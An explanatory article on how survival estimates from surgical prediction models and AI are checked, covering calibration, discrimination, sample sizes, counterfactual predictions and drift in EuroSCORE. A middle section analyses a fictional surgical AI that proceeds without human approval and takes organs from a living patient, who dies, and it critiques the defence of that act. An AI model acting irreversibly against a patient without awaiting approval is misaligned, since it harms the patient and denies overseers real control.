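# Survival estimates made by surgical AI: how accurate they are and who checks them

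## What a survival estimate claims and how it can be checked

A survival estimate gives the probability that a patient will be alive at the end of a stated period. Surgical teams use these estimates to decide whether to operate, to explain the odds to patients and families, and to compare an operation with its alternatives. Statistical models have produced them for decades, and machine-learning systems and language models now do too. Some systems give a separate estimate for each course of action, such as a 75% chance of survival with the operation and 0 to 10% without it. Such an estimate is a claim about a group of patients, and it can be checked by finding that group and counting how many survived.

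### One patient, a hundred patients and a time window

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give wording a doctor might use to explain a 30% risk of death within five years: of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model leads us to expect 70 to be alive at five years and 30 to have died. Likewise, a 75% survival estimate means that 75 of 100 such patients are expected to live, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Because a single patient's survival or death is compatible with that estimate, one case can refute only an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%.

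A survival estimate describes a group of patients, and someone has to choose that group. A 70-year-old who needs an emergency operation belongs to the group of all 70-year-olds who have that operation, but also to the smaller groups who have kidney disease as well, or who have the operation at one particular hospital. Survival may differ in each. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem, and Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude from it that truly individual risks do not exist. They also measured how far one person's estimate depends on the modeller's choices. Using real and synthetic data on ovarian tumours, they trained 59,400 models that differed in training sample, modelling method, definitions of the measurements and hospital of origin, then ran them all on the same 100 patients.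 On average the models separated malignant from benign tumours very well. Yet for a single patient, even with 10,000 training cases per model, the middle 95% of the estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average. When only the training sample varied, the span was 4 points, so more data of the same kind would remove only a small part of the variation. These models predicted cancer, not death, and the spans would be narrower for a rarer outcome.

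Small training samples also make survival estimates more uncertain. Riley and colleagues developed two models to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one using data from 40,830 patients and the other using data from 500. For one patient, the small-sample model estimated a 76% chance of survival, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 42% to 92%. Most models output only the estimate, without the interval.

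A survival percentage has no definite meaning without a time window. If the risk of death were constant over time, a 75% chance of being alive at five years would correspond to a 99.5% chance at 30 days, whereas a 75% chance at 30 days would leave about 3% of patients alive after a year. Real conversions vary because risk after major surgery tends to be concentrated in the first days and weeks, but nobody can compare two estimates, or check either, without knowing the time window for each. The outcome also needs a definition. CRASH, a calculator for patients with brain injury, estimates the risk of death at 14 days and the risk of death or severe disability at six months, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

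### How models produce the figure

Nearly all of these models start from records of past patients: what doctors knew before treatment, and who was alive at the end of the window. Logistic regression assigns a weight to each item of information, adds up the weighted items and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

According to the TRIPOD reporting standard, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, researchers mostly use logistic regression for short windows such as 30 days and Cox regression for long ones such as ten years. Cox regression is a survival model. It uses the time of each death, and it copes with censoring, where a patient's follow-up ends before anyone knows the outcome. It starts from a baseline survival curve S₀(t) and raises it to a power that depends on the patient:

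S(t | x) = S₀(t)^exp(b·x)

If baseline survival at one year is 90% and the patient's hazard (the rate of dying at any moment) is twice the baseline, the estimate is 0.9², or 81%.

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees, each of which splits patients by a series of yes-or-no questions about things like age or a blood result. Neural networks pass the data through layers of weighted sums and can use scans and monitor signals as well as tabular data. These flexible methods can find patterns that a regression misses. They can also overfit, which means they fit chance patterns in the training data, and their estimates for new patients then tend to be too extreme.

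### Ranking patients and getting the level right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who die as higher risk than patients who survive. The usual measure is the C-statistic. Each patient who died is paired with each patient who survived, and the C-statistic is the share of pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the C-statistic equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

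Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 75% of the patients with an estimate of 75% survive. A model can have either property without the other. Take ten patients, five of whom die within the window, and three invented models:

| Model | Survival estimates | Deaths expected | Deaths observed | C-statistic | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
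| A | 50% for all ten | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 95% for the five who survive, 90% for the five who die | 0.75 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| C | 80% for five, of whom four survive; 20% for five, of whom one survives | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Model A has the right overall level and cannot tell one patient from another. Model B ranks the patients perfectly, and every family that heard "90%" lost someone. Only Model C would help with a decision. (The last column comes up again below.)

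In practice, too, a score can rank patients well but misestimate their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their C-statistics, which measure ranking, were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for the NICE version of the Framingham score, but the Framingham score overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham score would select nearly twice as many, 206. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that machine-learning studies across medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

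### The measures of calibration

The event in these measures is, by convention, death. Below, p is a patient's estimated risk of death, so the survival estimate is 1 − p. The outcome y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient lived.

Calibration-in-the-large compares totals. Its simplest form is the ratio of observed to expected deaths, Σy / Σp. A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than the model predicted, so its survival estimates were too high on average. Some studies report the calibration intercept instead, which is the α in

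logit(probability of death) = α + logit(p)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Its target is 0, and a positive value again means that the model underestimated deaths.

The calibration slope concerns the spread of the estimates. It is the β in

logit(probability of death) = α + β · logit(p)

and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an α of 0, true odds are the square root of the stated odds, so an estimate of 90% survival (9 to 1) corresponds to 75% in reality (3 to 1), and an estimate of 10% corresponds to 25%. Overfitting typically produces this pattern. A slope above 1 means that the estimates sit too close to the average. The family of algorithm is a poor guide to which error to expect. *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, a comparison of seven algorithms that distinguish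 two types of diabetes, reports slopes on external data of 0.90 for logistic regression, nearly 1.00 for a neural network and 1.41 for a random forest.

A model can have a good intercept and slope and still be wrong in the middle of its range, so statisticians prefer the calibration curve. It plots the observed proportion of events against the estimated risk, either for groups of patients (often tenths) or as a smoothed line. A perfect model lies on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without to draw the curve. They advise against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, whose P value doesn't show the direction or size of an error. A curve with a confidence band is far more useful. In one example from Riley and colleagues, on breast cancer recurrence, the group with an estimated risk of 20% had a true risk somewhere between about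 25% and 45%.

A model with a perfect calibration curve can still be wrong about particular patients. If half the people with an estimate of 75% really have a 95% chance of survival and the other half 55%, the curve will look right because the two groups average 75%. A model would avoid this error if its estimates matched the true proportion of survivors for every combination of patient characteristics, but Van Calster and colleagues call that level of calibration utopian.

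The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number, the average squared gap between estimate and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. The score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. A model that assigns every patient the overall death rate d scores d(1 − d), which is 0.25 when half the patients die and 0.09 when one in ten does. A score of 0.09 is therefore excellent in the first case but no better than the baseline in the second. The scaled score, 1 − (score / baseline), accounts for this difference. Model C in the table has a scaled score of 0.36. Model B ranks patients perfectly but has a scaled score of −0.63, which is worse than assigning every patient the overall death rate.

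Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show how these measures respond to recalibration, the adjustment of a model's probabilities to fit a new place or period. They tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Before recalibration, there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. Afterwards, the ratio of observed to predicted cancers was 1.00, and the Brier score had fallen from 0.133 to 0.118. The AUROC stayed at 0.911 because recalibration changes the probabilities but not the order in which they rank the patients.

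Their guidance covers 32 measures and narrows them to a short core: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the estimates for patients with and without the event, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. The version in the *Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same list. Net benefit measures whether a model improves decisions. It is the share of patients whom the model rightly flags for treatment, minus the share whom it wrongly flags, with the second share multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the risk at which doctors would act. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for extensive surgery for every woman on the same data, so the model helped modestly. Good discrimination and calibration do not by themselves justify using a model for decisions, and van Amsterdam,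 van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a well-calibrated model can even harm patients if its predictions are partly self-fulfilling.

### How many patients a check needs

Suppose a system correctly gives each of 100 patients a 75% chance of survival. The number who survive will still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 4.3. It will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 75, or between about 67 and 83, 95% of the time. A count of 70 survivors is therefore consistent with the estimate but barely supports it, because 70 would be just as unsurprising if the true figure were 65%. With 1,000 patients, the range is proportionally narrower, between 723 and 777.

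The low figure is harder to check. If none of 30 patients survives, the true survival rate could still be well above 0%. If each patient had a survival chance of s, the probability of 30 deaths in a row would be (1 − s)³⁰. That probability is 21% when s is 5%, and it drops to 5% only when s reaches 9.5%, so a true rate of nearly 10% remains compatible with the record. (A stricter convention, which allows a 2.5% chance of error, puts the limit at nearly 12%.) After n deaths and no survivors, the upper limit is about 3/n, or 3% after 100 cases and 1% after 300. One survivor among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

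A claim of "0 to 10%" survival needs at least about thirty cases to support it, even if every patient died. Those cases still can't show whether the chance of survival is zero or one in ten, a difference that matters a great deal to a patient. They are also slow to collect, because few patients who could have an operation go without one. Those who do are seldom typical.

### Old records, other hospitals and future patients

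In testing a survival estimate, the choice of patients matters as much as their number. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, define validation as showing that a model works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data were used to build it. Testing a model on its training data overstates its accuracy.

Internal testing uses patients from the population the model was developed on. The developers may hold back part of the data for testing, rotate which part they hold back (cross-validation) or refit the model on random resamples (bootstrapping). These methods detect overfitting but cannot show how well the model performs where patients, laboratories or treatments differ.

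External validation tests the finished model on patients from another period or place. Performance usually drops. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on external patients, and that only a third of the studies had done external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that nobody can declare a model externally valid for good, because performance varies between places and a model can drift, losing accuracy as patients, treatments or records change.

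Both kinds of test can use old records. In prospective testing, researchers finalize the model first, record each estimate before anyone knows the outcome, and wait until the period it covers has ended. This prevents anyone from adjusting the model to fit known outcomes, and the test uses only information that was available when the decision had to be made. Barreñada and colleagues add that prospective studies allow tighter definitions of what doctors measure and how. However, a five-year estimate takes five years to check. If clinicians can see the estimates during the test, the estimates may also change the treatment and therefore the outcome.

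### Estimates under an action

Everything so far concerns what happens to patients under the care they actually receive. "75% if we operate, 0 to 10% if we do not" is a different sort of claim. Each half is an estimate under an action:

P(alive at t | patient's data X, action a imposed)

Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, write the same quantity as a risk, Pr(Tᵃ ≤ τ | X), where Tᵃ is the time at which the patient would die under treatment strategy a and τ is the end of the window. The survival estimate is 1 minus that risk. It assumes the treatment is imposed, whereas an ordinary model describes similar patients whose doctors had reasons for the treatments they chose. *Making predictions under interventions* describes a shortcut that its authors believe is widespread: change the model's inputs to what they would be after a treatment, then read the new estimate.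 They do not expect the result to be accurate.

Each patient's outcome can be observed under only one action. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which applies the economics of missing data to treatment choice, calls the outcomes under the other actions "logically unobservable". Suppose surgeons operate on 60 of 100 patients, and 45 of the 60 survive. Of the 40 they do not operate on, 2 survive. The observed survival rates are 75% and 5%, as in the opening example. If the surgeons had operated on all 100, between 45 and 85 would have survived. The total would be 45 if none of the other 40 survived the operation and 85 if all of them did. If the surgeons had operated on nobody, between 2 and 62 would have survived. These ranges overlap, so the counts alone do not prove that operating helps. The width of each range is the number of patients who did not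 undergo the action in question, which is 40 for operating and 60 for not operating.

Narrowing the ranges requires either random assignment or assumptions. Randomized trials are preferable, but Keogh and Van Geloven note that they may have strict entry criteria, few patients and short follow-up. Researchers therefore rely mainly on ordinary patient records and correct for who received which treatment. This works only if the records contain the factors that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. The obvious check is to compare the estimates for a treatment with the outcomes of patients who received it, but this can also mislead because doctors chose which patients to treat that way. Better methods of checking are recent. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that made predictions of this kind, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

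*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) divides the checking into two tasks: testing whether the assumed treatment effect is right, and testing whether the predicted risks are accurate if it is. The second task uses test data built with the same assumed effect as the model, so a model could pass even if it assumes the wrong benefit from surgery. The paper calls the first task more challenging. One of its proposals for that task is to repeat the test with effects 10% or 20% larger and smaller, which measures how much a wrong assumption would matter but not whether the assumption is wrong.

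## A fictional surgical AI that acts on its own estimates

"A Kindness, or The Inevitable Consequence of Perfect Inference" is a short story that samhealy posted on the forum LessWrong on 12 December 2023. Its fictional surgical system, DARIUS (Diagnostic Autonomous Robotic Intervention & Unsupervised Surgery), estimates patients' chances of surviving one month under different courses of action and can operate without a surgeon. Some real research robots estimate the next step of an operation, but no robot in clinical use appears to estimate survival and act on the result. The story is a good test case because it contains nearly all the figures needed to check DARIUS's decision.

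It is written as an open letter from Dr Schnauss, who ran the hospital's surgical robotics department when a patient died there. Schnauss goes through the hospital's timeline entry by entry and argues that DARIUS did not malfunction.

### The night of the operation

Patient A, aged 49, has type 1 diabetes and has waited two days for a donor pancreas. Patient B, aged 38, has liver cancer that has spread to the pancreas. A donor arrives at 02:33. DARIUS estimates A's chance of survival at 61.5% and takes A into surgery, as its rules allow. At 02:47 Dr Roe, the only person monitoring the system, leaves for the toilet and forgets to switch it to a restricted mode that limits its physical actions to emergency care.

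A minute later A has a seizure. DARIUS stabilises A, but at 02:52 it lowers its estimate of A's chance of survival after the transplant to 31%, and B now looks like the better recipient. Its rules require it to ask for human approval before such a change of plan, so it sends a request to the monitoring room and another two minutes later. Nobody answers, and at 02:57 it goes ahead. It detaches the new pancreas from A and starts to remove half of A's healthy liver, to transplant both into B.

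Roe returns at 03:03 and tries to cancel the operation. DARIUS pauses, displays its survival figures and prompts Roe to confirm. Roe phones Schnauss instead, and at 03:07 Schnauss tells Roe to let the operation continue. B wakes at 03:20 with good vital signs, and A dies at 03:29.

### The missing survival figure

Schnauss complains that the hospital's timeline omits crucial figures, and supplies two of them: B's chance of survival is 53% without the organs and 74% with them. Schnauss never gives A's chance of survival after the organs are removed, written here as x.

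| Course of action | A's chance | B's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete A's transplant | 31% | 53% | 0.84 |
| Give the organs to B | x | 74% | 0.74 + x |

The story doesn't give DARIUS's exact decision rule, but DARIUS seems to be trying to maximise the expected number of survivors. Under that rule, the switch is better only if x is above 10%, because B gains 21 points and A must lose fewer than 21 of the remaining 31. A would have to keep about a third of that chance after losing the new pancreas and half a liver mid-operation. Nothing in the story rules this out, but Schnauss has studied the logs and had every reason to print the number if it helped the case.

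DARIUS could also have stopped the transplant and closed A up with the liver intact, or given B the donor pancreas alone. Schnauss mentions a second-best alternative but doesn't say what it was or what its odds were.

Schnauss rightly objects to journalists who compared DARIUS's one-month figures with doctors' six-month ones. But one month is also a choice, and it may favour B, whose cancer has already spread. A comparison at one year or five years could favour the other patient. Schnauss also insists that the optimal course of action is a fact and not a decision. But even if every estimate were correct, someone in the department chose the rule for combining them. A rule that only counts survivors makes any living patient with poor odds a possible source of organs.

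### The claim of 0.12% accuracy

Schnauss's main evidence for the estimates is that they were "accurate to within 0.12%" in a test on 10,000 patients who were not in the training data. This is most likely a claim about calibration-in-the-large, meaning that the average estimate differed from the overall survival rate by no more than 0.12 percentage points, or 12 survivors in 10,000. It can't mean that each estimate was within 0.12 points of the outcome, because a patient either lives or dies, so an estimate of 53% misses by 47 or 53 points.

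A test of that size cannot establish such fine accuracy. If every patient had about a 50% chance of survival, the standard error of the observed survival rate would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005

or 0.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1 point either way. To reduce the margin to 0.12 points, the testers would need

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.0012² ≈ 667,000 patients.

The test needs the most patients when each has a 50% chance of survival. If every patient had a 95% chance, about 127,000 patients would be enough. A test on 10,000 patients would be enough only if fewer than about 4 in 1,000 died, which is hard to believe of a department that treats patients like A and B.

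The testers may have found a gap of 0.12 percentage points or less. At 50% survival, a perfectly calibrated model would come that close by chance 19% of the time. A model whose average estimate was off by half a point would do so 12% of the time, so the result barely helps tell the two apart.

Even if DARIUS's estimates were exactly right on average, that would not support the decision about A, because a model can be right on average without being able to tell which patients are more likely to survive. DARIUS acted on an estimate it made during an operation, just after a seizure, when A's estimated chance of survival had halved in 17 minutes. Schnauss doesn't say at what stage of treatment DARIUS made its estimates for the test patients, or how many of them were in a position like A's. If 30 were, and they survived at about the estimated rate, the margin of error on A's 31% would still be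 about 17 percentage points either way. At the top of that range, A's chance with the transplant would be 48%, and the switch would be worthwhile only if x was above 27%.

### Estimates for operations that nobody performed

The test on 10,000 patients could check DARIUS's estimates only for the treatments those patients received, but the choice between A and B also depended on an estimate for a course of action nobody took. A's death is not evidence against the 31% estimate, because DARIUS never completed the transplant. B survived and later defended the department in public. B's survival fits the 74% estimate, but a patient with a 53% chance would probably have survived too.

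Researchers have methods for estimating what would have happened under another treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) sets out the conditions under which a model fitted to patients from before a new treatment arrived can predict how later patients would have fared under the old one. The method estimates the average effect among the patients who got the new treatment, and it relies on the model also holding for the later population. Records of ordinary pancreas transplants might support such an average for patients like A, but DARIUS needed a figure for one patient at one moment.

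*Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) builds on a technique that puts a prediction interval around the outcome a single patient would have had under the other treatment. The technique needs calibration data from people who received that treatment, and the paper supplements a small group of them with synthetic outcomes from a model. The figure that decides the case, x, has the least data behind it. There is probably no calibration group for x at all, because hospitals are unlikely to have records of patients who lost a partly attached pancreas and half a healthy liver in the same operation.

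Testing such estimates has a similar problem, because anyone who used the procedure in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* to check DARIUS's figures for untaken actions would be comparing them with other estimates of how long the patients would have survived.

### How the half-finished operation changed the odds

Schnauss argues that the odds favoured B even more strongly at 03:03 than at 02:52. That is probably true, but DARIUS's own actions had shifted the odds. By then the donor pancreas was in an ice bath and part of A's liver was gone, so A's chance of survival if Roe cancelled must have been lower than the earlier 31%.

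Call A's chance after a cancellation a, and suppose B's two figures had not changed. In percentage points, continuing is better than cancelling when

x + 74 > a + 53

which means that A must lose fewer than 21 points by it. At 02:52, when a was 31, x had to be above 10. Once a falls below 21, continuing is better even if it is certain to kill A. Six minutes of surgery could therefore have turned a plan that cost lives on average into one that saved them. The low estimate for A was also partly self-fulfilling, since DARIUS responded to it by taking away the organs A needed.

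Roe and Schnauss had to decide based on the situation they faced, so the odds at 03:03 were the right ones for them to use. Whether DARIUS should have started depends on the odds at 02:57, but Schnauss uses the 03:03 odds to defend both decisions.

### Four minutes to approve

Schnauss's best argument is that there was no time to verify the system's reasoning. A was in the middle of surgery, DARIUS was waiting for an order, and Schnauss writes that both patients would have died if anyone had stopped to check. A supervisor who can't check a recommendation before the deadline has to accept it or overrule it, and accepting is often sensible when the system has a good record. The danger of delay is easy to believe in A's case.

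The claim that a short delay would have killed B is hard to reconcile with DARIUS's own figures. Since 02:28, DARIUS had steadily estimated that B had a 53% chance of surviving a month without the organs. It began preparing B for surgery at 03:02, a minute before Roe returned. Either a few more minutes would not have killed B, or the preparation had already made the 53% estimate out of date. The restricted mode that DARIUS entered during the pause also allowed emergency care for patients at immediate risk of death.

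The argument also compares continuing only with waiting, but Roe could have confirmed the cancellation, which would have taken seconds and required no check of DARIUS's logic. Whether that would have saved A depends on a, which Schnauss doesn't report.

Much of the time pressure came from DARIUS's earlier decision to proceed without an answer. A was stable at 02:50, and DARIUS already had authority to finish A's transplant. The rules, as Schnauss describes them, require it to request approval but apparently not to wait for it. As a result, the first human decision came after the pancreas was out, when a refusal would have far worse consequences than ten minutes earlier. Schnauss fairly criticizes the hospital's design, which gave DARIUS one wire to one terminal watched by one person. With a phone line, DARIUS might have reached another doctor before it acted.

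Between 03:03 and 03:07, Schnauss had only Roe's explanation, which was based on DARIUS's summary. DARIUS, the system whose judgement was in question, had produced every survival figure in that summary. The summary would have looked just as persuasive if the 31% had been badly wrong. Schnauss admits to having trusted DARIUS implicitly and left checking the logs until afterwards.

### The department's case for its own system

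The later review was no more independent. Schnauss's department designed DARIUS, and Schnauss approved the operation, then read the logs and found no malfunction. The logs record how DARIUS got from its estimates to its plan, so a reviewer can use them to find a mistake in the reasoning, but not to check whether 31% of patients in A's position would have survived. That would require outcomes from many such patients, preferably counted by someone outside the department. The story doesn't specify who ran the 10,000-patient test.

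Schnauss also finds convincing confirmation of the estimates' accuracy in the case of three former interns who went to prison for trying to draw the relatives of high-risk patients into life insurance fraud. The case shows that the interns trusted the estimates enough to commit a crime, but even a successful fraud would have proved little about calibration, because they only needed DARIUS to pick out the patients most likely to die.

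Schnauss argues that A's death doesn't count against DARIUS by comparing the case to a casino, where a sensible gambler prefers a game with an 80% chance of winning to one with a 20% chance and does not switch after a single loss. One death is weak evidence against almost any estimate, but the gambler knows the odds in advance, while the accuracy of DARIUS's odds is in dispute. Schnauss also writes that a good Bayesian updates on each result, and then that the better game "always will be" the better one. These statements conflict, because enough losses should change the gambler's mind about which game is better.

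## EuroSCORE: how a cardiac surgery score lost its calibration

EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, estimates an adult's risk of dying after heart surgery. Surgeons use it to advise patients and to compare hospitals. Unlike the fictional DARIUS, it has a published formula, and hospitals in many countries have compared its estimates with their own death counts. By 2010, the first version, released in 1999, was predicting nearly twice as many deaths as occurred, though it still ranked patients well by risk.

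### The formula and a worked patient

Hospitals in eight European countries collected the data for the first version of EuroSCORE between September and December 1995, according to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*. That version came as a logistic formula and as an additive score, which a doctor could work out by adding up points.

For the current version, EuroSCORE II, Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012), in *EuroSCORE II*, used 22,381 operations that 154 hospitals in 43 countries had performed over twelve weeks in 2010. They fitted a logistic regression to three quarters of the patients and tested it on the rest. The constant and the weighted risk factors add up to L, the log-odds of death. Take a 72-year-old woman who needs an urgent bypass operation and a new aortic valve:

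| Item | Contribution to L |
|---|---|
| Constant | −5.325 |
| Age 72 (13 × 0.0285) | 0.371 |
| Female | 0.220 |
| Breathless on light exertion | 0.296 |
| Moderately reduced kidney function | 0.304 |
| Moderately reduced heart function | 0.315 |
| Urgent operation | 0.317 |
| Two major procedures | 0.552 |
| **Total** | **−2.950** |

Age counts as 1 up to 60 and rises by 1 a year after that, so 72 counts as 13. Her estimated risk of death is 5.0%, so her survival estimate is 95.0%. If she had already had a heart operation, L would rise by 1.119, which would triple her odds of death and lower her survival estimate to 86.2%.

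The estimate can be misleading if surgeons leave out some of a patient's details. Nashef warned them at the launch that the estimate for an 89-year-old would look appallingly low until they entered the patient's kidney function. For an 89-year-old man having a planned bypass, with no other risk factors, the formula gives a 1.1% risk of death. If his kidney function is severely reduced, which is common at that age, it gives 2.6%.

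The 95.0% has no fixed time window, because the outcome is death before discharge from the hospital that operated. Nashef and colleagues would have preferred to use 30 or 90 days, but hospitals could supply 30-day outcomes for only 57% of patients and 90-day outcomes for 44%. Mortality at 30 days was almost the same as hospital mortality. But among the patients with 90-day data, 4.8% died in hospital and 6.0% had died by 90 days.

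EuroSCORE II also cannot estimate survival without an operation, because its data come only from patients whom surgeons had agreed to operate on.

In the test group of 5,553 patients, 232 died and the model predicted about 219 deaths. The C-statistic was 0.81. This was an internal test, since the patients came from the same hospitals and the same twelve weeks as the development data. Calibration in the highest-risk patients is harder to judge. In one comparison of 15,952 patients, the tenth of patients with the highest estimates had 280 deaths against 283 predicted. But estimates within that tenth ranged from 8% to 86%, so overestimates for some patients could have cancelled out underestimates for others.

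### Fewer deaths than predicted

Nashef and colleagues also ran the original logistic score on the 2010 patients. It predicted that 7.57% of them (about 1,690 people) would die, but only 3.9% (about 870) did. The additive score came closer, at 5.8%. A surgeon who quoted the logistic score was telling patients that the operation was nearly twice as dangerous as it was, though the error seems small when stated as survival (92.4% predicted, 96.1% observed).

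*Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers a complete national series from 2002 to 2016, shows the gap widening:

| Age group | Year of study | Average predicted mortality | Observed mortality | Observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | First | 7.9% | 5.1% | 0.65 |
| 70–79 | Last | 10.6% | 3.0% | 0.28 |
| 80 and over | First | 14.2% | 8.9% | 0.63 |
| 80 and over | Last | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.29 |

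EuroSCORE already predicted too many deaths in 2002, three years after its publication. By 2016 it was predicting more than three times as many deaths as occurred in both age groups. Deaths fell while predicted risk rose, either because patients were sicker or because hospitals were recording risk factors more thoroughly. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* attributes the overestimation to better care around the time of the operation.

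EuroSCORE II replaced the original, but its own data are now 16 years old, slightly older than the original's 1995 data were when the team collected the new set. Nashef told the 2011 conference that work on EuroSCORE III had started. In 2026 the EuroSCORE website still lists "EuroSCORE 3" as in development and gives EuroSCORE II as the current calculator. Royal Papworth Hospital is looking for partners to support the work. Saito, Tateishi and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* that the new version "has recently been developed", but they cite no source, and the project's own account is probably more reliable.

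Newer checks of EuroSCORE II have found errors in both directions. In UK data from 2012 to 2019, its average predicted mortality was slightly too high, at about 3.2% against 2.8% observed. At one centre that performs bypass surgery, its prediction was too low. *Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* reports 44 deaths there within 30 days, against 31 predicted.

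### Why the ranking stayed good

The original logistic score had a C-statistic of 0.79 on the 2010 patients, hardly worse than the new model's 0.81. The C-statistic depends only on the order of the estimates. If better care halves every patient's odds of death, a patient whose risk was 20% now has an 11% risk, and a patient whose risk was 4% now has a 2% risk. Both old estimates are now about double the true risk, but the first patient is still more likely to die than the second, so the C-statistic barely changes.

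The ranking of patients by risk changes only when care improves much more for some patients than for others. In cardiac surgery, the improvement was only slightly uneven. The weight for age, taken on its own, fell from over 0.06 in the 1995 data to 0.049 in the 2010 data, so old age had become somewhat less dangerous, but the change was far too small to disrupt the ranking. A hospital that monitored only the C-statistic would have had no warning that the probabilities were wrong.

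### Recalibration step by step

Because the ranking was still useful, a hospital could have kept the old score and corrected its probabilities. In a hypothetical hospital with 2,000 patients, the score gives half of them a 4% risk of death and the other half 20%, so it predicts 240 deaths. Only 130 die, 30 in the low-risk half and 100 in the high-risk half.

The simplest correction changes only the intercept. The hospital adds the same number to every patient's log-odds and picks the number that makes the total come out right:

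logit(new risk) = −0.706 + logit(old risk)

This multiplies everyone's odds of death by 0.49. The new risks are 2.0% and 11.0%, and the predicted total is 130. But the formula now expects 20 deaths in the low-risk half, where 30 patients died, and 110 in the high-risk half, where 100 died. The estimates are too far apart, so the hospital also has to adjust the slope:

logit(new risk) = −1.208 + 0.714 × logit(old risk)

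| Version | Deaths in low-risk half | Deaths in high-risk half | Total | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 40 | 200 | 240 | 0.64 |
| New intercept | 20 | 110 | 130 | 0.64 |
| New intercept and slope | 30 | 100 | 130 | 0.64 |
| Observed | 30 | 100 | 130 | – |

The fit is perfect because two numbers can always match two groups. Real patients' estimates are spread over the whole range, so some error would remain. The hospital should also test the corrected score on later patients.

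The bypass centre with 44 deaths needed only the first step, because its calibration slope was 1.008, very close to the target of 1. Its intercept was 0.385, and adding that to the log-odds of the 72-year-old woman would raise her estimated risk from 5.0% to 7.1%. However, 44 deaths are too few to estimate the correction precisely. The 95% interval for the intercept runs from 0.080 to 0.691, which corresponds to a risk of 5.4% to 9.5% for her, before allowing for any other error in the score.

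Nashef and colleagues recommend a quicker method: multiplying the estimate by the hospital's ratio of observed to predicted deaths. This centre's ratio was 1.44, so the woman's risk would be 7.2%, almost the same answer. The shortcut fails for the sickest patients. A patient with an estimated risk of 80% would get 115%, whereas the intercept method gives 85%.

If the weights are out of date, researchers can refit the whole model. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2026) did this with Dutch registry data and tested the result on 16,374 Swedish operations, where calibration improved. According to a summary by CTSNet, a surgical education site, the original EuroSCORE II tended to underpredict deaths among high-risk patients. Part of that shortfall probably comes from the longer time window, because EuroSCORE II estimates deaths in hospital,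 while the refitted model estimates deaths up to 120 days.

### Drift in machine-learning models

Replacing logistic regression with machine learning doesn't prevent drift. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, using the UK's national cardiac surgery audit. Their data covered 227,087 operations at 42 hospitals between January 2012 and March 2019, and 2.76% of the patients died in hospital. They trained five models on the operations from 2012 to 2016, using the same risk factors as EuroSCORE II, then tracked the performance of those models and EuroSCORE II month by month from January 2017.

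The researchers measured each model's performance with the C-statistic, the F1 score, net benefit, the Brier score and the expected calibration error. The F1 score combines the share of deaths a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The expected calibration error is an average gap between estimated and observed risk. The researchers then combined all five measures into one score, with higher values better.

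| Model | C-statistic, 2017–2019 | Combined score, 2017–2019 | Fall in combined score, early 2017 to early 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.834 | 0.728 | 0.029 |
| Random forest | 0.835 | 0.727 | 0.024 |
| Logistic regression, newly fitted | 0.819 | 0.717 | 0.021 |
| Neural network | 0.813 | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Support vector machine | 0.819 | 0.634 | 0.018 |
| EuroSCORE II | 0.800 | 0.541 | 0.014 |

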